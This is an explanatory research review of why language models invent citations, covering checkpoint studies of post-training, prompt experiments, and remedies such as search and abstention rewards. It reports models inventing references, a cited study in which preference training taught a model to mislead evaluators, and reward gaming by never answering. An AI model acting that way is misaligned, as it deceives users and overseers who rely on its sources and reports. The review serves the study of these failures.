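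Some of those misses were probably real papers that the author had not cited. Smaller versions in particular named popular papers too often. Taylor and colleagues do not count invented and wrongly chosen papers separately, so the table gives only an upper limit on how often the models invented papers. They do report that some invention occurred. Citing by title was more accurate than citing by an identification code, but it made smaller models more prone to hallucination.

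Naboulsi counted invented citations in base models. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's base model with 8 billion parameters, invented at least one citation in 9.4% of its answers, so models can invent citations without preference training. The study also shows how much more often models invent citations after each stage of post-training.

### Twelve checkpoints and 900 questions

Naboulsi tested three series of checkpoints. One is from OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other two are from the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Tülu 3, which the institute built from Llama 3.1 base models. Each series has four checkpoints: the base model, the model after learning to imitate sample answers, the model after preference training, and the final release. The last training step in Tülu 3 rewards answers that a program can verify, so it does not depend on raters, although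 some of Naboulsi's tables label it RLHF.

Of the 900 questions, 300 are about well-known works, 300 about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 300 about works that do not exist. Each group covers US federal case law, science and medicine equally. Naboulsi checked the titles of the non-existent works against four databases and rejected any that came close to a real title.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

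- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, but no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked for the citations in bibliographic and court databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those the program could not confirm. A real work cited with the wrong year or venue counted as real, but a real title attached to another real paper's authors counted as invented.

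The main rates are the share of answers with at least one invented citation. An answer with no citations counts as free of invention, which favours base models because they seldom cite anything and often just repeat the prompt. Naboulsi excludes answers whose only citations were impossible to check.

### Most of the rise comes before preference training

The table pools all questions and prompts. The last column shows the fraction of citing answers that contain at least one invented citation.

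| Model and stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with an invention | Citing answers with an invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| After sample answers | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| After preference training | 76.1% | 49.4% | 64% |
| Final release | 76.3% | 48.9% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| After sample answers | 61.5% | 35.6% | 57% |
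| After preference training | 79.8% | 51.1% | 63% |
| Final release | 80.3% | 52.8% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| After sample answers | 66.6% | 28.5% | 42% |
| After preference training | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| Final release | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

Post-training greatly increased the share of answers with invented citations in all three model series. Training on sample answers accounts for 60% to 68% of the increase, and preference training for 34% to 38%. The final step, after preference training, changed the share little. After training on sample answers alone, the models invented citations in 29% to 36% of their answers, so a chat model can invent citations often without any preference training.

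The increase came mainly from the models citing more often. OLMo 2 cited something in 5% of its answers as a base model and in 76% as a final release, but at both stages just over 60% of its answers with citations included an invented one. For Tülu 3 70B, that share was 48% both before and after post-training. It rose clearly only for Tülu 3 8B, from 44% to 65%.

Real citations became more common too. In Tülu 3 70B, the share of answers with checkable citations and no detected invention rose from about 10% to about 43%. Post-training seems to have taught these models to cite more often, not specifically to invent citations.

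Preference training also increased the number of citations per answer. Among Tülu 3 8B's answers with citations, the average rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. If every citation had the same independent chance of being fake, this increase alone would raise the share of these answers with at least one fake citation from 57% to about 63%, the share Naboulsi found. Under the same assumption, the extra citations also account for the whole increase in the other two models. So there is no sign that preference training made individual citations less reliable.

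If preference training rewarded citations without anyone checking them, we would expect more citations of both kinds. But whoever compared the answers may instead have preferred longer ones, which have room for more citations. Naboulsi doesn't report who compared the answers used to train these models, or whether they looked up any references.

### Well-known, obscure and non-existent works

Naboulsi's best-known figures, a rise in invention from 4.8% to 56.7%, apply only to questions about obscure real works. They are estimates from a statistical model, not raw shares of answers. That model's published coefficients imply roughly the following rates for all three types of question.

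| Type of work | Base model | Final release | Odds of an invention multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known | 3% | 43% | 22 |
| Obscure but real | 5% | 57% | 26 |
| Non-existent | 18% | 77% | 15 |

The odds are the chance of an invention divided by the chance of none. A rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 75% means odds of 3.

Naboulsi had predicted that invented citations would increase most for obscure real works. A model that only lacks knowledge should treat obscure and non-existent works alike, because it can recall neither. If rewards had trained it to invent citations, it should do so most where the incentive is strongest, which Naboulsi expected to be where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to recall it.

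The results did not support the prediction. At each stage, the odds for obscure works grew 1.09 times as much as the odds for well-known works (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is not a reliable difference. The study was also too small to settle the question, because Naboulsi collected only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints. With 12, the analysis would miss an effect of the expected size about a quarter of the time.

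Naboulsi noticed the shortfall after seeing the result and added three checkpoints, following a rule fixed before collecting their answers. They were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B. With 15 checkpoints, the analysis had an 83% chance of detecting the expected effect, but the ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), so if anything the odds for obscure works rose slightly less steeply.

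This counts against the idea that post-training teaches models to invent selectively, but only weakly against the rater-reward account. Raters who don't look anything up should reward an invented reference about a non-existent case as readily as one about an obscure case, so their preferences should raise *a* for all three types of question.

If *a* rises by the same amount for every type of question, the invention rate should rise most, in percentage points, where recall fails most often. The fitted rates follow that order, rising about 40 points for well-known works, 52 for obscure ones and 59 for non-existent ones. This is only a rough check, because in the statistical model the odds grow by the same factor at every stage, whereas most of the actual growth came at the first.

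### Asking for citations

The strongest result comes from changing the prompt and leaving the model alone. The table gives fitted shares of answers with an invention.

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, 12-checkpoint analysis | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained, 12-checkpoint analysis | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base, 15-checkpoint analysis | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
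| Post-trained, 15-checkpoint analysis | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points with 12 checkpoints and by 41.5 with 15. Naboulsi found a difference of at least 38 points in each of law, science and medicine.

Part of the 47.8 points comes from the fall in the base models. The three original base models mostly stopped citing altogether when asked for citations, so the fall doesn't show that they were careful. The Qwen base model did the opposite, and its raw share of answers with an invented citation rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi cannot explain this, but concludes that a model released as a base model may not behave like one. The rise in post-trained models is more dependable, because it barely changed when the three checkpoints were added to the analysis.

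A request for citations might also increase inventions just by making answers longer. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs tests this. It raised the post-trained model's rate of invention to 45%, while the request for citations raised it to 74%. Length therefore matters, but it cannot explain most of the effect.

The next table gives raw shares of answers with an invention for each type of question, with base and post-trained checkpoints combined.

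| Type of work | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Long answer requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations most for questions about well-known works, even though the models should have recalled a suitable source most often for these. A likely reason is that the request was for at least two citations, so a model that remembered the famous paper answering the question may still have had to invent the second. Questions about non-existent works often led to invented citations even without the request, so their rate had less room to rise.

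Asking for citations tripled the rate in law, from 17.9% to 53.7%, but raised it by only about 10 points in science and medicine. Legal answers also contained the most citations under this prompt, 1.9 on average.

Adding one sentence that allowed uncertainty reduced invented citations for every type of question. The sentence gave the models no new knowledge, so it must have lowered *a*. Across all checkpoints, the share of answers with an invented citation fell from about 34% to 11%. The share with citations but no detected invention fell less, from about 34% to 21%, so invented citations fell more than real ones. The size of the effect varied greatly between models.

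Naboulsi concludes that invented citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that the study doesn't prove it. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions. If a user asks for two sources and the model can recall only one, it may invent the other to comply, even though no rater ever preferred a fake citation. The prompt experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for citations.

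The number of citations also explains part of the effect. In the analysis of 15 checkpoints, a request for citations raised the odds of an invented citation 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.3, but the adjustment does not separate the causes cleanly, because the request itself increases the number of citations.

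The results may not apply to commercial models, because the main study didn't test any. In an earlier pilot with a Claude Haiku model, asking for a long answer multiplied the odds of an invention by 6.3, while asking for citations multiplied them by only 2.8.

### One annotator and an unstable judge

Naboulsi, the paper's only author, hand-labelled all the citations used to test the AI judge and did so without seeing its verdicts. Nobody else labelled them, so it is unclear how often another person would have agreed with the labels.

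The first stage of checking also accepted too many invented citations. In a hand-checked sample of 20 citations that the program had confirmed as real, eight were invented. Naboulsi therefore had the judge re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and it classified 27% of them as invented. Without this correction, the final rate for obscure works would be 49.8% instead of 56.7%, and the main result of the prompt experiment would be 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

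The judge's behaviour also changed. It classified 37% of the citations as invented in the first part of the run and 49% in the next, although the mix of citations was almost the same. It also searched less for a while, but when its searching recovered, the share it classified as invented did not return to its earlier level. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some stages of training more than others (*p* = 0.83), so the shift may have distorted the rates without creating the differences between stages.

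Naboulsi warns that the study may also miss invented legal citations. The judge had no access to the court database that the program used, and a web search may confirm that a case name exists without confirming its volume and page. The direction of the changes is more reliable than any single rate, because these errors can't easily explain an increase from 3–9% of answers to 41–53%.

Naboulsi also tested whether the final Tülu 3 8B model's internal activity differs between real and invented citations. A classifier trained on this activity as the model produced citations told the two apart with an AUC of 0.886 on questions not used in its training. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements in general did no better than guessing on the citations.

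The model's activity differed between real and invented citations, even though it wrote both. Naboulsi stresses that this does not show the model knew which ones were fake. The classifier used activity at the words of the citation itself, so it may have picked up differences in wording. Naser's classifier, which used only the text of references, had a similar AUC of 0.876 on a different set of citations.

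### Sample answers about unfamiliar facts

The large increase after imitation fits Schulman's argument that sample answers can teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Researchers have tested that argument by fine-tuning models (training them further on a smaller set of examples). The models learn to reproduce the sample answers, and no rater compares their output.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the fine-tuning examples contain facts that are new to the model. The model hallucinated more as the share of new facts grew, according to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). Examples that the model could probably already answer improved its accuracy on test questions and preserved its earlier knowledge, according to the summary of the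 same work in *Gradual Learning* (2024).

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its answer imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 sample answers that each cite a court case, and the model already knows 700 of the cases. The other 300 answers train it to write a case name and citation even when it does not recognise a suitable case. If those 300 answers said instead that no case came to mind, the model should learn to say that. The content of the unfamiliar examples could therefore raise or lower *a* even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

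Fine-tuning on new facts can also affect unrelated answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers became more likely even where they were irrelevant. If the same happens with references, an author's name from a sample answer might turn up in citations on other subjects.

These experiments are good evidence that training on sample answers can cause a model to make false statements even when no raters are involved, but they are only indirect evidence about citations. Most of the earlier studies asked factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, and a wrong answer to such a question may name a real person or place.

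The institute used the same post-training recipe for both Tülu 3 models, which allows an indirect comparison. Among answers that cited sources, the share with an invented citation rose after imitation from 44% to 57% in the 8B model but fell from 48% to 42% in the 70B model. One explanation is that the larger model already knew more of the facts in the sample answers, so imitating them gave it less practice at stating things it did not know.

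This is only one pair, and the larger model would probably recall more of the tested works anyway. Naboulsi did not measure how many sample answers cited works the base models could not recall. The total increase after imitation also has a simpler explanation, since base models that had often repeated the prompt learned to answer questions. To separate these effects, a researcher could sort the sample answers by whether the base model can recall the cited work, then train one copy of the model on each group.

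### Rewards for convincing answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators misjudged a model's answers more often after preference training. Either the flawed reward or reinforcement learning in general might have caused this, so the researchers repeated the training with a reward that depended only on correctness. A model earned it only if its answer was right or its program passed every test.

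With this reward, the models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training did not improve the explanations, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the original, imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its answers were wrong.

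Unlike Naboulsi's comparison of published checkpoints, this experiment changes the reward itself. It supports the general mechanism behind the rater-reward account, because rewarding what convinces people had effects that rewarding correctness largely avoided. But the evaluators were judging answers and programs, not looking up references, so the experiment doesn't show that models learned to invent citations to persuade people.

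It also does not show that people would make the same mistakes with citations, which are usually easier to check than a program. A direct test of the rater-reward account would train two copies of one model on raters' comparisons of the same answers with citations. Only one copy's raters would be shown, before comparing the answers, whether each cited work exists.

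## What happens when one cause is removed

Developers have several remedies for invented citations, and each is also a rough experiment on one cause. Search gives a model real works to cite, which lowers *u*, the share of requests for which the model cannot come up with a suitable one. Rewarding abstention adds no knowledge, but it lowers *a*, the chance that the model writes a reference anyway.

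### Giving the model search

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal research companies in the United States, sell tools that fetch documents from a legal database and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of these tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

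Magesh and colleagues do not say how many of these answers cited an invented case. None of the 20 examples they print names a nonexistent case. The closest is a Westlaw answer that relies on a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Most of the others misdescribe a real decision, and several state the opposite of what the court held. The researchers chose these examples, so other answers may still have cited invented cases. They also mention a user who reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

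Most of the causes Magesh and colleagues identify are failures in finding or reading real documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by somebody else. It probably did so because the plaintiff's surname matched the judge's first name. Search gave the tool a real case to put in its answer, where a model without search would have had to decline or make something up.

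The rare-knowledge and rater-reward accounts both predict that invented cases should nearly disappear once a model is given real ones. On the rater-reward account, this is because a model trained to give answers that look sourced can use real sources when it has them. The unsupported claims that remain fit the rater-reward account slightly better, since raters who never open a source cannot penalise a claim that the source doesn't support. But these claims may also remain because case law is hard to read. Search tools can also restrict citations to retrieved documents, as the academic assistants that Tay describes do, so they can prevent a model from inventing cases as well as supply real ones.

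General assistants with web search still make up some of their links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on research questions. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so the pages had probably never existed. These figures don't measure how many works were invented, because a model can garble the address of a real paper and the archive misses some real pages.

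A model with access to search may still write a link from memory. Four of the OpenAI models together produced about 110 dead links, none of which had an archived copy. Genuine search results usually include some pages that have since gone offline, and about 60% of the dead links from the two Claude models pointed to such pages. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) likewise warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still make up or corrupt entries while processing the results.

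Checking the output helped more. When three newer models could test their links with the urlhealth program and replace the bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives 1.8% as GPT-5.1's share of probably invented links after checking, which is inconsistent with 0.6%, but both figures are far below 16%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

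### Taking search away again

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) describes something close to the reverse experiment. It compared newer and older models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more references than their 2025 predecessors. The number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three, even where the share of references that were fake did not rise.

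The paper conjectures that developers trained the newer models with search tools and rewarded them for backing claims with retrieved sources. Without the tools, the models kept citing and made up what they would normally have looked up. If so, rewarding real, retrieved sources can also raise *a* when the model later has to answer from memory, even without careless raters. But the paired models differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained the same model with and without search to test the idea.

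### When guessing stops paying

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose changes the incentive to guess and leaves the model's knowledge alone. Each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, giving it earns on average

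*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is positive only when *q*, the chance of being right, is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. With a 90% chance it earns 0.6, so answering is better. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking corresponds to *t* = 0.

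A reference that a model assembles from typical names and titles is almost never real, so even a small penalty for false references should make guessing score worse on average than giving no reference. But the model can learn to avoid such guesses only if it has some signal that it is guessing.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks, and they want graders to state the threshold in the question. One model can then, in principle, do best under two graders who set different thresholds. If the graders keep their thresholds secret, a cautious model will do best under one and a bold model under the other.

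### Changing the reward and the documents separately

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a fixed penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Under that reward, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" in the same group both score −1, so training does not favor abstaining over answering wrongly.

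They also trained copies by imitation, without any reward. Some copies imitated correct answers to every question, while others imitated "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

| Further training | No documents: wrong | Abstained | Right | With documents: wrong | Abstained | Right |
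| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.1% | 14.8% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 37.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 75.2% | 0% | 24.8% | 58.9% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Imitating correct answers and "I don't know" | 33.5% | 46.6% | 19.9% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
| Reward: abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer | 63.3% | 0% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52.2% |
| Reward: abstaining scores better than a wrong answer | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 44.4% |

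When the model had no documents, the reward that did not penalize abstention cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. Right answers were 5.7 points lower than with the other reward, but only 1.1 points lower than before training. Qwen2.5 7B's right answers fell more, from 22.7% before training to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, as in the formula *u* × *a*. Adding documents reduced wrong answers by 15.6 points under the reward that punished abstention, but by only 1.7 points under the reward that did not. Under the second reward, the model was already abstaining on many questions it could not answer, so the documents mainly turned abstentions into right answers.

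Imitation could raise or lower the rate of wrong answers, depending on what the model copied. Copying correct answers eliminated abstention and raised wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, as expected from Schulman's argument about sample answers. Copying "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge lowered wrong answers to 33.5%, but it also lowered right answers by 12 points. With the reward that didn't penalize abstention, the model abstained about as often as when it copied "I don't know", and right answers were 11 points higher.

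### One model with an adjustable threshold

A fixed penalty trains a model for a single confidence threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model for all thresholds, using the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a new threshold drawn at random for every training question. Wrong answers became less common overall, but the model refused about as often whether the prompt asked for high or low confidence.

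He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a standard training step that divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The scores lie 1.5 points either side of the average with a 3-point penalty, and 4.5 points either side with a 9-point penalty. Dividing these distances by the standard deviation gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can have an effect in groups that also contain right answers, but such groups were rare.

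He and colleagues dropped the division. The penalty then became very large for thresholds close to 1 and could have destabilised training, so they gradually scaled down all the points at high thresholds. Multiplying the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same positive number does not change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

With these changes, a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base did respond to the threshold. On eight benchmarks, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from about 55% to 41%.

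The model's parameters are the same at both thresholds, so they contain no more information at 0.9 than at 0.1. The threshold in the prompt affected only how readily the model answered.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but rewards it for accurately stating how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls its version RLCR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's true chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high.

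This reward alone would not stop a model from inventing citations. If the true chance is *q* and the model states it honestly, the average reward is *q*², which is never negative. A model could therefore invent a reference, give it a confidence of 0% and receive no penalty. The user or a program would still have to discard it.

### Checked and unchecked rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, came closest to comparing checked and unchecked ratings. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, both already fully post-trained, with different rewards. One reward was an AI judge's rating of each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10, made without looking anything up. Another came from a model that compared the answer with web pages retrieved in advance and gave 1 point if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

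| Further training | 8B: false claims in long answers | 8B: wrong short answers | 4B: false claims in long answers | 4B: wrong short answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Unchecked quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Checked against web pages | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

The unchecked rating made long answers slightly less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate. The checked reward greatly reduced errors in both. On PopQA, a question set that includes many little-known subjects, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and its abstentions rose to 55.2%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When asked to guess on every question, it scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Its knowledge had barely changed, so almost the entire drop in wrong answers came from declining to answer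 more often.

In short biographies, the training mostly removed false details. It cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

Under the checked reward, a model could maximise its score by never answering, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so always earns the full point. Chen and colleagues prevented this by also penalising the model for drifting too far from its original version. When they made that penalty too weak, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers.

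The two rewards differed in more than checking. The AI judge scored completeness and style as well as accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 10, while the other reward was all or nothing and depended only on facts. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. A judge with the same broad instructions and access to the web pages might have done better, or might still have given more weight to detail than to truth.

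### Why a cure does not identify the cause

Rewarding a model for abstaining lowers *a* whether the model learned to guess by imitating academic writing or because raters liked answers that looked sourced, so the drop doesn't show which one taught it to guess. Search has the same limitation, since it gives the model real works to cite and so reduces the need to invent them, even if unchecked ratings taught the model to always cite something.

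Wei and colleagues checked every answer for correctness during training, but a reward that scored abstention the same as an error still eliminated abstention. Training the model to copy only correct answers had the same effect. A model can therefore learn to guess without unchecked ratings, which weakens any version of the rater-reward account in which careless raters are the only possible cause.

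The unchecked rating used by Chen and colleagues tests whether such ratings alone can cause false claims. It raised the share of false claims in long answers by 3.5 percentage points in the larger model and 1.9 in the smaller one, which is weak support for the rater-reward account. Both models had already been through post-training and rarely abstained, so *a* had little room to rise. The effect could be much larger in a model that had never had preference training.

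None of these training experiments counted invented citations. A model that often declines factual questions may not do the same when asked for references. In tests, Haiku 4.5 abstained often on factual questions but seldom on requests for references.

### The missing experiment

Naboulsi says a real test has to vary the reward itself. To test the rater-reward account this way, researchers would have to train copies of one model on ratings that differ only in whether someone checked the citations.

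The experiment should start with an open model that has been trained on sample answers but not on preferences, such as the version of Tülu 3 from before its preference training. The model would write pairs of answers to questions that call for a source. In some pairs, one answer should invent a reference and the other should decline to give one, because raters' choices between them teach the model what to do when it cannot recall a work. The researchers would look up every cited work, then randomly divide the raters into two groups. Both groups would compare the same pairs under the same instructions, but one would see "exists" or "does not exist" beside each citation and the other would see "not checked", so that the labels draw both groups' attention to the citations.

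Direct preference optimisation would suit this test because it needs no separate reward model, which might fail to learn what the informed raters knew. Training several copies of the model per group would show how much the results vary by chance.

The test would use obscure but real works, chosen in advance, and the models would answer from memory. Comparing a single pair of copies on 400 such works would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of invented citations from 50% to 40%, if the answers are independent. The researchers should also count abstentions and correct references, and ask for a best guess each time to check that both copies remember the same amount.

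If the copy trained on checked ratings invents fewer citations than the copy trained on unchecked ratings, either the unchecked ratings raised the starting model's rate of invention or the checked ratings lowered it. Comparing both copies with the starting model shows which happened, as these made-up figures illustrate.

| Starting model | After unchecked ratings | After checked ratings | Interpretation |
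| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | Unchecked ratings increase invention |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | Unchecked ratings leave an existing habit in place |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | Preference training increases invention, but checking makes no difference |

The first result would directly support the explanation that raters reward invented citations. The second would mean that invention began earlier, in pretraining or with the sample answers, and that careless raters only failed to correct it. In the third case, the increase might come from longer answers or from following requests for sources more closely, and the researchers would need to check whether the informed raters had rejected the invented works.
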